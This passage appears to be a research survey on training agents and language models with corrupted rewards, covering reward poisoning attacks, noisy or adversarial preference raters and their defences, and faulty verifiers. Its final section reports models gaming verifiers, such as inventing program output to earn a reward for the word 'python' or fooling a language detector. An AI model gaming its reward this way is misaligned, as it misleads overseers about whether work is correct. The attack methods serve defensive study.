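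The lead of the critic's general version was much smaller with noise that doesn't move rewards between intervals. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds on the four robots. One added Gaussian noise, and the other two replaced some rewards with random values, either between −1 and 1 or from the full range of possible rewards. The general version won or tied in 10 of the 12 cases, against 7 for the reward predictor. Applying the same 5% rule to the published scores gives uncorrected PPO 7 as well, including all four cases with Gaussian noise. None of these kinds of noise makes a worse reward look better on average, so there is little to correct. The critic's biggest win was on Reacher with replacements from the full range, where it scored −8.4, PPO −31.4 and the reward predictor −43.5. It lost on HalfCheetah with replacements between −1 and 1, scoring 2,332 against 2,779 for PPO.

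A little noise can improve an agent's performance. On Hopper, uncorrected PPO scored 2,123 with accurate rewards and 2,699 with Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues also saw some agents learn faster from corrected noisy rewards than from true ones. Both papers suggest that the noise makes the agent explore more, but neither isolates that effect. Because noise can raise scores, a correction that brings an agent close to its noise-free score hasn't necessarily recovered the true reward, and the score isn't good evidence that it has.

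Both papers list sensors, people and adversaries as sources of error, but all their experiments use synthetic random noise whose distribution depends only on the true reward. Their success therefore doesn't carry over to errors tied to a particular situation. For example, a critic trained on the short-circuited shower sensor would learn to expect a reward of 1 there and wouldn't correct the error.

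### The same budget, spent at random or on chosen actions

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) kept the amount of corruption fixed and varied only where it fell. The experiments used eight environments: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, a simulated swimmer and four simpler tasks, including CartPole. The adversary could see each state, action and reward, but didn't know which learning algorithm the agent used or how the environment worked. It was limited in how many rewards it could change, how much it could change each one, and how much it could change in total during an episode.

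Under random corruption, the adversary changed rewards at random moments, whatever the agent was doing, while under targeted corruption the change depended on the agent's action. Xu, Zeng and Singh tried two targeted methods, which choose the actions differently. The table gives the results on Hopper for two learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, which scored 3,502 and 3,496 with accurate rewards.

| Rewards changed | TD3, random | TD3, targeted A | TD3, targeted B | SAC, random | SAC, targeted A | SAC, targeted B |
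|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 |

When the adversary could change 1% of the rewards (6,000 of 600,000), random changes lowered TD3's score by less than 1%. Changes aimed at chosen actions lowered it by 95% with one method and 73% with the other.

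These figures are averages over ten runs, and the runs behind the middle of the table differed widely. With SAC at 1%, the reported spread under each targeted method was more than 1,100 points. This variation may be why method B appears to do less damage at 2% than at 1%. The scores also understate the harm, because each is the true score of the best policy the agent had at any point in training. A designer who sees only corrupted rewards wouldn't know which policy that was.

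The same adversary, with the same budget, causes all the corruption in the table, so the source of the error can't explain why the training results differ. The errors differ in whether they depend on the agent's action, and this determines whether the robot runs almost normally or hardly moves forward.

Random corruption is weak because it shifts every action's average reward by the same amount. On Hopper, the adversary could change a reward by up to 25. Doing this in 1% of steps shifts the average reward by 0.25, while a good policy earns about 3.5 per step. Xu, Zeng and Singh prove that such a shift can't do any real harm if all episodes have the same length. If episode lengths vary, the shift can favour longer or shorter episodes, as in CartPole.

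Random reward corruption can hurt training in practice. On HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length, randomly corrupting 1% of the rewards lowered TD3's score from 9,610 to 7,694 and DDPG's from 9,341 to 6,622. The corruption didn't change which policy was best, so the loss presumably comes from the extra variance, which makes that policy harder to find in the time available.

An adversary using targeted corruption needs to change few rewards because the agent seldom returns to an action that looks bad, which also made UCB vulnerable in the two-door example. Xu, Zeng and Singh checked this on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill, and found that after the first few rounds of training the agents rarely took an action that would have triggered a change to the reward. Xu and Singh (2023) went further in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement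 Learning*, using limited corruption to steer agents towards policies the adversary had chosen.

Targeting largely failed against one version of DQN in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. The more damaging of the two methods varied by task. Some problems may be hard to corrupt. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises which decision problems with a linear structure an adversary can exploit and which are inherently robust.

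### A false sense of security

Xu, Zeng and Singh warn that tests against weak attacks can give "a false sense of security". Researchers had evaluated an earlier robust algorithm against an adversary who reverses the sign of every reward. If the adversary can corrupt only a limited number of rewards, this attack reaches the limit almost at once. When limited to 1% of the rewards, it did about as much damage as random corruption. TD3 still scored 3,157 on Hopper, and SAC scored 3,521, slightly more than it did with accurate rewards.

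TD3 has no defence against corrupted rewards, yet it kept 99% of its Hopper score when 1% of the rewards were changed at random. A defence could therefore pass such a test without having any effect.

The comparison included only standard agents, so it doesn't show how a protected agent would do. The changes to the reward were also large. On Hopper, a change of 25 is about six times the average reward per step that even an excellent policy earns, and a designer who knew the plausible range of rewards could clip anything outside it. In the tasks with a small set of actions, the damage was limited when each change was small, which suggests that clipping would help. An adversary could respond by making smaller changes more often, but it would then need a larger budget.

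The distributional reward critic might not help much against targeted corruption. If an adversary alters nearly every reward for some action, the altered value becomes the most common one for that action, and the critic learns it as the true reward. The critic drops the most extreme 1% of readings at each end when it estimates the reward range, which might filter out a few very large changes. Chen and colleagues tested the critic only on random noise.

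### Defences and benchmarks since 2022

Some newer defences start from a model of the attacker. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make a particular policy look best by a certain margin. The defender can therefore learn something from the size of a policy's lead. Suppose the margin is 0.1. If door B appears to beat door A by exactly 0.1, the attacker may have created the lead. If B leads by 0.3, the lead is real, because the attacker had no reason to change anything. The defence chooses the policy with the best worst-case true reward, and the paper covers both a known and an unknown margin.

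An attacker can also learn how the defence behaves. In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic treat the problem as a repeated game in which the attacker adapts from round to round. Their defence repeatedly adjusts one of its own parameters with a bandit algorithm designed for payoffs that an opponent controls. Its losses, relative to the best parameter in hindsight, grow only with the square root of the number of rounds. Simpler defences that ignore how the attack works can keep losing at a constant rate against an attacker who learns. Experiments in three environments support this.

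Both defences depend on assumptions about the attacker's goal, whereas the confusion-matrix methods assume that nobody chooses which rewards are wrong.

General robustness benchmarks have mostly used random noise. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment. Its published reward tests use zero-mean Gaussian noise. On a version of HalfCheetah that two agents control together, this noise lowered the scores of both algorithms tested. With a single agent trained by PPO, the results suggested that noisy rewards in training might improve performance in a clean environment, much as on Hopper.

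One experiment in this benchmark compares chosen disturbances with random ones, though it disturbs the observed state rather than the reward. Gu and colleagues let a language model choose disturbances to a four-legged robot's observations within fixed limits, and these lowered the robot's score more than random disturbances from the same range. Xu, Zeng and Singh found the same pattern for rewards, using a much more specialised adversary.

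Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPiano*, built a harder test in which up to five simulated robot hands play the piano. They disturb rewards with Gaussian noise, with uniform noise, and by adding a constant, which is a weak test when every performance of a piece has the same length. PPO's performance fell most when the hands' actions or starting positions were disturbed. On Debussy's *Clair de Lune*, SAC and a version of it designed for disturbed actions held up better than PPO under Gaussian reward noise, and another algorithm, EPPO, did worst overall.

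A robustness test that reports only reward can also miss damage caused by noise. In one *OmniPiano* experiment, noise in the observations barely changed the agents' reward but roughly halved their score for playing the right notes, from about 0.29 to 0.15. The reward includes credit for moving fingers close to the right keys, so an agent can earn much of it without playing the piece correctly.

Neither benchmark reports an experiment in which reward errors depend on the agent's action, so an agent as vulnerable as TD3 could score well on both benchmarks' reward tests. Gu and colleagues' software already lets an adversary control the observed reward, so researchers could use it to compare random and targeted corruption, with and without each defence.

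## Experiments with careless, biased and malicious raters

Researchers can study careless, biased and malicious raters with the same form of data, preference labels, in which a rater picks the better of two clips. Most experiments simulate the rater, which is much faster than asking people. A program adds up the true rewards in two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the clip with the higher total, but makes mistakes according to a rule.

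### Six simulated raters

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) built a benchmark from six simulated raters and tried two training methods on it. The stronger method, PEBBLE, first lets the agent explore without reward, so the early clips show varied behaviour. It then repeatedly collects labels, fits a reward model to them and trains the agent on that model's rewards.

The table describes the raters. Its last two columns give PEBBLE's results with five of them, which come from *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). In Walker, a two-legged robot has to walk, and the maximum score is 1,000. Button Press is a robot-arm task scored by success rate.

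| Rater | Rule | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the better clip | 877 | 100% |
| Skip | Declines to judge if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour | 904 | 100% |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips are close | 931 | 100% |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | 763 | 99.8% |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time | 749 | 93% |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so errs mostly on close pairs | not tested | not tested |

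The Myopic rater gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip get about 65% of the weight.

Across four tasks, Lee and colleagues similarly found that both training methods did fairly well with the three raters that never give a wrong label, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic raters. The Stochastic rater's behavior exactly matches the reward model's assumptions, so its errors cause no bias, but they reduce how much the model can learn from a limited number of labels.

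In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, PEBBLE scored higher with raters who skipped questions (Skip, 776) or called ties (Equal, 743) than with the Oracle (620). This may be partly because a tie shows that two clips are nearly equal, while a forced choice records only which one is better.

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model toward 95% certainty in each label instead of 100%. It barely helped on Walker when 10% of the labels were wrong, because smoothing softens every label equally and doesn't separate wrong labels from right ones.

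### Dropping suspicious labels

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, adds a filter to PEBBLE that computes the reward model's loss on each label. If the model gives a label probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$. For example, if the model gives a 90% probability that clip A is better, a label for A has a loss of 0.11 and a label for B has a loss of 2.30. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so a large loss is a sign that the label is wrong.

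The filter's threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the opposite label. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.1$ this is about 2.35. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold plus an allowance. The allowance is larger early in training and when losses vary a lot, because even correct labels can have a high loss when the agent starts to behave in new ways. RIME reverses a label if its loss exceeds $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9, which means the model's predicted probability for that label is below 0.001. It does not train on labels between the two limits.

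An untrained reward model can't be used to identify suspicious labels, so RIME gives it a warm start by training it to predict the novelty bonus that guides the agent's early exploration.

The table shows the results when 30% of the labels are wrong at random. Hammer is another robot-arm task.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
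| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE, dropping the labels with the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

RIME's average score across five error rates up to 30% was higher than PEBBLE's on five of six tasks. The exception was Cheetah, a running robot, where RIME scored 602 and PEBBLE 605.

Only part of RIME's advantage comes from filtering. With the Oracle, which makes no mistakes to filter, RIME scored 959 on Walker against PEBBLE's 877. With 30% random errors, RIME scored 741 on Walker using both the filter and the warm start, 457 using only the filter, and 483 using only the warm start. RIME also needs more labels as the error rate rises. At 30%, halving the number of labels lowered its Walker score to 493 and its success rate on Button Press to 39%.

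### Limiting the pull of each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every label but limit its influence. Their method, R3M, treats wrong labels as rare outliers. For label $i$, let $g_i$ be the learned reward of the preferred clip minus that of the other clip. The Bradley–Terry model gives the label a probability of $\sigma(g_i)$. R3M adds a separate correction $\delta_i$ for each label, and chooses the rewards and the corrections together to minimise

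$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\ln\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big].$$

(The published formula puts the penalty outside the average, which only rescales $\lambda$.) The first term is the usual loss. The second is an ℓ1 penalty, which charges $\lambda$ for each unit of correction and so keeps many corrections at exactly zero. For given rewards, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\!\Big(\ln\big(\tfrac1\lambda-1\big)-g_i,\ 0\Big).$$

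When $\lambda = 0.2$, the logarithm is about 1.39. A label that agrees with the model by a gap of 3 gets no correction, while a label that contradicts it by a gap of 2 gets a correction of 3.39. Without the correction, the second label would push the gap up with a strength of $1-\sigma(-2) = 0.88$. With it, the strength is $1-\sigma(1.39) = 0.2$. A wrong label still pulls the rewards in the wrong direction, but no label can push harder than $\lambda$, so it can't outweigh many right ones.

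For problems with finitely many states and actions, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned rewards is of order $(s+SA)/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels, $s$ is the number of wrong labels, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, but the bound stays above zero if a fixed share of labels is wrong.

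The R3M experiments used three simulated robots and three kinds of rater. One rater followed the Bradley–Terry model with extra randomness, one was myopic, and one, called irrational, got the clearest pairs wrong. The table gives the results for the irrational rater as a fraction of what an agent achieves with the true reward.

| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, standard | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, standard | Ant, R3M | Hopper, standard | Hopper, R3M |
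|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

When the rater reversed the clearest quarter of the labels and got the rest right, neither method trained a good policy. R3M did better with the other raters. With the most short-sighted one, it raised HalfCheetah's score from 0.69 to 0.79, and with the most random one it raised Ant's from 0.53 to 0.66. Results often varied more between runs than between methods.

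R3M's gains with the random rater are puzzling. Extra randomness in the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to shrinking every reward by the same factor, so the standard method already fits such a rater correctly and there are no outliers to find. R3M may help simply because capping each label's influence stabilises training on limited data.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A filter such as RIME's works best on random errors, because many of them fall on clear pairs, where a wrong label has a much higher loss than a right one. If the reward model is 95% sure of a pair, a wrong label has a loss of 3.0 and a right one 0.05. If it is 55% sure, the losses are 0.80 and 0.60. When a rater errs only on close pairs, the wrong labels are therefore hard to tell from right ones by their loss.

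The reward model can also learn the raters' errors. Suppose raters misjudge 80% of the pairs in which one robot moves with a showy but useless gait. A model fitted to their labels will give the wrong answer a probability of 80% on such pairs. The wrong labels then have a loss of 0.22 and the correct ones a loss of 1.61, so a filter that drops the labels with the largest losses removes the correct ones first.

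Some patterns of error, however, do less harm than random errors. A rater who errs mainly when two clips are about equally good teaches the model little that is false.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested these effects by keeping the error rate fixed and changing where the errors occurred. The table shows their Cheetah scores.

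| Where the wrong labels fall | RIME, 30% | PEBBLE, 30% | RIME, 40% | PEBBLE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 473 | 466 | 309 | 234 |
| On similar clips | 381 | 399 | 270 | 231 |
| On clips that differ in the force the joints apply | 440 | 307 | 114 | 135 |
| On pairs the reward model is least sure of | 182 | 322 | 2 | 188 |
| On similar clips the reward model is unsure of | 295 | 514 | 0 | 280 |

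When 40% of the labels were wrong, RIME learned nothing from the last two raters, while PEBBLE, which has no filter, still learned something. These raters concentrate their errors on the pairs that could teach the reward model most. Lee and colleagues had found that agents learned Quadruped better from labels on uncertain pairs than from labels on random ones. The raters also mislabel different pairs as the model's uncertainty changes. No person could follow the fourth rule exactly, since raters can't see what the reward model is unsure of, but people and models may well find some of the same pairs difficult.

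The results differ between robots. On Walker with 40% errors, RIME scored 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they were random. Across seven patterns and three robots, patterned errors gave RIME a lower average score than random ones in 18 of 21 cases at a 10% error rate, but in 10 of 21 at 20%. Each score is an average of five runs, and the runs varied widely.

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can beat RIME in most settings. That is true if RIME is compared with the best of three other methods in each setting, which it beat in 39 of 84 settings with patterned errors. But a designer would have to know in advance which of the three to use. Against PEBBLE alone, the method it builds on, RIME had the higher average in 54 of the 84 settings. It won 24 of 28 on Quadruped and 20 of 28 on Walker, but only 10 of 28 on Cheetah. Gupta and Joshi more cautiously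 say that methods without a filter can beat RIME in some settings.

A designer who knows which labels are likely to be wrong can give them less weight or remove them. Li and colleagues did this with RIME on Walker, where they knew the errors would fall on the labels for the most similar clips. This consistently improved on plain RIME when they also knew the error rate. When they didn't know the rate, they kept only the half of the labels least likely to be wrong, which helped at error rates of 30% and 40%.

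### Students, annotators and a vision-language model

Real raters don't follow any of these rules exactly. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students knew only the goal, and they supplied 100 labels in batches of ten. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function experts had written for the task. The robot still learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME, and it did much better than with PEBBLE.

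If 40% of labels were wrong at random, the random-flip formula would give a factor of 0.2, and 100 labels would be worth about 4 perfect ones. An agent could hardly learn a backflip from labels that noisy, so the students' disagreements probably weren't random. They may have been mostly about close pairs. The students may also have had their own idea of a good backflip, in which case some disagreements weren't errors.

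An experiment with a vision-language model as the rater supports the first explanation. Li and colleagues showed pairs of images from a version of CartPole to three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL and asked each which pole was closer to upright. They trained some agents on the models' answers and others on labels with the same share of random errors. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Wrong labels | Score with the model's labels | Score with random errors |
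|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time, yet its agent did far better than one trained on equally frequent random errors. Most of its mistakes were on images that looked alike, so it still ranked very different images correctly. When a model was wrong 7% of the time, its errors did more harm than random ones. The larger models had only one training run each, so this reversal could be chance.

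In a harder task, a robot arm had to push a football into a goal. The models mislabelled between 30% and 46% of pairs, and no agent learned the task, whether its training labels contained the models' own errors or random ones. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on language models with two widely used sets of human labels, one for conversations with an assistant and one for summaries of online posts. They used a version of R3M for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Claude 3 Sonnet, another language model, then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 800 prompts. The table shows how often Claude 3 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers.

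| Method | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after filtering out doubtful labels | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Filtering improved the summaries but made the conversations worse, while R3M improved both. With 800 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 percentage points, so R3M's lead of about four points over plain DPO is suggestive but not conclusive.

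R3M gave a nonzero correction to 1.2% of the conversation labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain errors, and Claude agreed less often with the corrected labels. But R3M corrects any label the model assigns a probability below $1-\lambda$, so these percentages depend on $\lambda$ and include honest choices between close answers. R3M still outperformed DPO when the researchers reversed additional labels at random.

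### Flips chosen to do harm

Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the right labels and how RIME's filter works. The attacker reverses the labels that, once reversed, would differ least from the reward model's predictions, so the filter is likely to keep them. The table compares RIME's scores under this attack with its scores under random errors, with 30% of labels wrong in both cases. Sweep Into is a third robot-arm task, and scores on the arm tasks here are total rewards instead of success rates.

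| Task | Random | Chosen by the attacker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 550 | +52% |
| Cheetah | 473 | 408 | −14% |
| Quadruped | 313 | 85 | −73% |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 713 | −74% |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 814 | −66% |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 87 | −95% |

The attack did more damage than random errors on all three arm tasks, but less on Walker, at every error rate from 10% to 40%. Labels that the filter accepts usually contradict the model only slightly, and on some tasks such labels may not matter much. Reversing the clearest pairs, as the irrational rater does, corrupts the rewards more but is easier to detect. An attacker's best compromise between damage and the risk of detection therefore seems to depend on the task.

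These experiments use a defence built for random errors. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested robust methods for fixed preference datasets on noise that wasn't designed to mislead. They study an agent that collects labels while it learns, and an attacker who can intercept those labels. To judge a new behaviour, the agent asks for $m$ comparisons with a fixed reference behaviour and estimates the reward from the share of wins.

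In a simulated grid where moving right was best, the attacker made an undefended agent learn to move down. The number of behaviours whose answers the attacker had to change grew more slowly than the length of training. The same was true of the number of rewards altered in the two-door example with UCB.

The defence assumes that the attacker can change at most $C$ of the $m$ answers about each behaviour, and that the agent knows $C$. It raises the observed share of wins $\bar o$ to

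$$\bar o + \frac{C}{C+m}\,(1-\bar o).$$

With $m = 1{,}000$ comparisons and a limit of $C = 50$ changes, a share of 0.50 becomes 0.524. Yang and colleagues intend this increase to keep the agent exploring behaviours that the attacker has made look bad. But the formula is the same for every behaviour, so it never changes which of two behaviours looks better. The proof that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy also requires $m$ to be so large that $C$ changes barely affect the average.

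In the test, the defended agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as an undefended agent that wasn't attacked. But the test was easy, because the attacker could change fewer than one answer in a million. With the values given for the grid, the paper's formulas set $m$ at about 8 trillion comparisons per behaviour and $C$ at about 5 million. So few changes would hardly mislead an undefended agent either. Yang and colleagues didn't test one against this limited attacker, so the result doesn't show that the defence made a difference.

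The table lists the kinds of rater on which researchers have tested each defence.

| Defence | Random errors | Patterned errors | Deliberate attack | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | Robots | Robots, many patterns | Robots | Five students |
| R3M | Language models | Robots, three patterns | No | Two sets of human labels |
| Removing labels known to be error-prone | No | Walker, similar clips | No | No |
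| Yang and colleagues' defence | No | No | One attacker on a grid | No |

RIME has the broadest record mainly because Li and colleagues tested it on raters it wasn't designed for. R3M hasn't had a comparable independent test. Such a test would be useful because R3M caps each label's influence without having to decide which labels are wrong, but the influence of many wrong labels that share a pattern can still add up.

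## Experiments on language models trained with faulty verifiers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes several answers to each question, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

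$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. Accurate rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier also accepts the second answer, the advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as the right one. If the verifier accepts or rejects all four answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

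### Random errors

Subtracting the mean reward cancels any error that raises all rewards equally. On average, random errors multiply the remaining difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers by $1-e_+-e_-$, where $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the two error rates. Rad and colleagues tested how this factor affects training by teaching Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They flipped test results at random and trained the model five times at each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems at the first attempt.

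| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Factor | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved when the factor was positive, hardly changed when it was zero and got worse when it was negative, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. The near-total collapse at −0.1 is surprising, though, because a factor so close to zero should act slowly. They suggest that failing models write longer answers. The training software gave no reward to answers it had to cut off, which may have pushed the factor further down.

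With a factor of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones, possibly because of the division by the standard deviation. When only 12.8% of programs are right, rejecting most of the right ones leaves few programs rewarded and makes the standard deviation small, so in a large group the average advantages of right and wrong programs differ by 1.6. Accepting 70% of wrong programs makes the standard deviation larger, and the difference falls to 0.7. The two figures are closer together for groups of eight, the size Rad and colleagues used. By the same formula, rejecting right answers should do more harm than accepting wrong ones once most answers are right.

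Other evidence that false positives are worse is weak. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also trained a model to write code. The best score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. Each setting had only one run, and the paper warns against concluding from the difference that one type of error is generally preferable. Even with both rates at 50%, where the marks carry no information, the best score was 0.781, so accurate marks could add only a little.

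Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that, as long as the factor is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. Their runs of 1,410 steps were too short to test this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* gave two small Qwen models many more answers per question to learn from, and the gap between noisy and accurate training persisted.

The prediction also changes if training includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller factor means a lower final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* used such a penalty for a fixed number of passes through the data, and random flips lowered its models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Part of that loss may have occurred because the main runs left out the usual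 limit on how far one update can change the model. Restoring the limit raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

Some models tolerate far more noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards of every answer to 40% of the questions. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B on the MATH-500 problems still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards. Training failed at 50%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, where the factor is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning before training.

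Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all answers to a question because they expected flipping individual rewards to do little harm. Gupta and Joshi found the opposite in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Reversing the rewards for up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. The reason may be that Gupta and Joshi's training method compares answers within a group. If a model answers a question correctly four times, accurate rewards are all 1 and reversed rewards are all 0, so the advantages are zero in both cases. If the verifier flips one of the four rewards, that correct answer has an advantage of −1.73, and training discourages it. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group.

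### Rewarding a single word

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. The clearest evidence is a controlled experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a verifier that was accurate apart from one error they had added. The table shows how often the trained models solved new sums on the first attempt.

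| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
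| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Rejecting a common format did almost no harm because the models stopped using it. False positives that a model could trigger did much more harm.

The rewarded word also changed the rest of the models' answers. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the invented output was about −33. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the sum in the ordinary way, mostly correctly. In both cases nearly every answer eventually contained the word and earned a reward of 1, so the advantages were all zero and learning stopped, leaving the "Certainly" models with a fairly good method and the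 "python" models with a useless one.

The error rate before training predicts these outcomes poorly. "Python" was rare in the models' early answers, so the verifier's initial error rate was low. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, limiting it to answers above the right one or to answers below it. This lowered the initial error rate but gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it rewarded the models for always erring in the same direction.

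A very high initial error rate can also be nearly harmless. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers were in English at first, so the factor started close to zero. Both models still learned to do the sums. Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that caused the language detector to make errors.

### Which triggers a model learns

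Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times to find out which phrases are dangerous for a verifier to accept. In each run, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular three-word phrase. Before training, they measured how often the phrase appeared and calculated its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of the answers that contain it. In the example with four answers, a phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = 0.58, while a phrase that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

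Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common, but rare ones died out and did little harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage caused a plateau, whether common or rare, because the model learned them along with correct methods. The table gives one example of each.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Product | True reward after training |
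|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.68 |

"Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat those instructions endlessly instead of answering.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as the product of the conditional advantage and the frequency, while Egashira and colleagues treat these as two separate factors. The product alone is misleading, because in the examples the best result came from a slightly negative product and the worst from a slightly more negative one. Each phrase had only one training run, and a time limit ended 18 of the 51 runs early.

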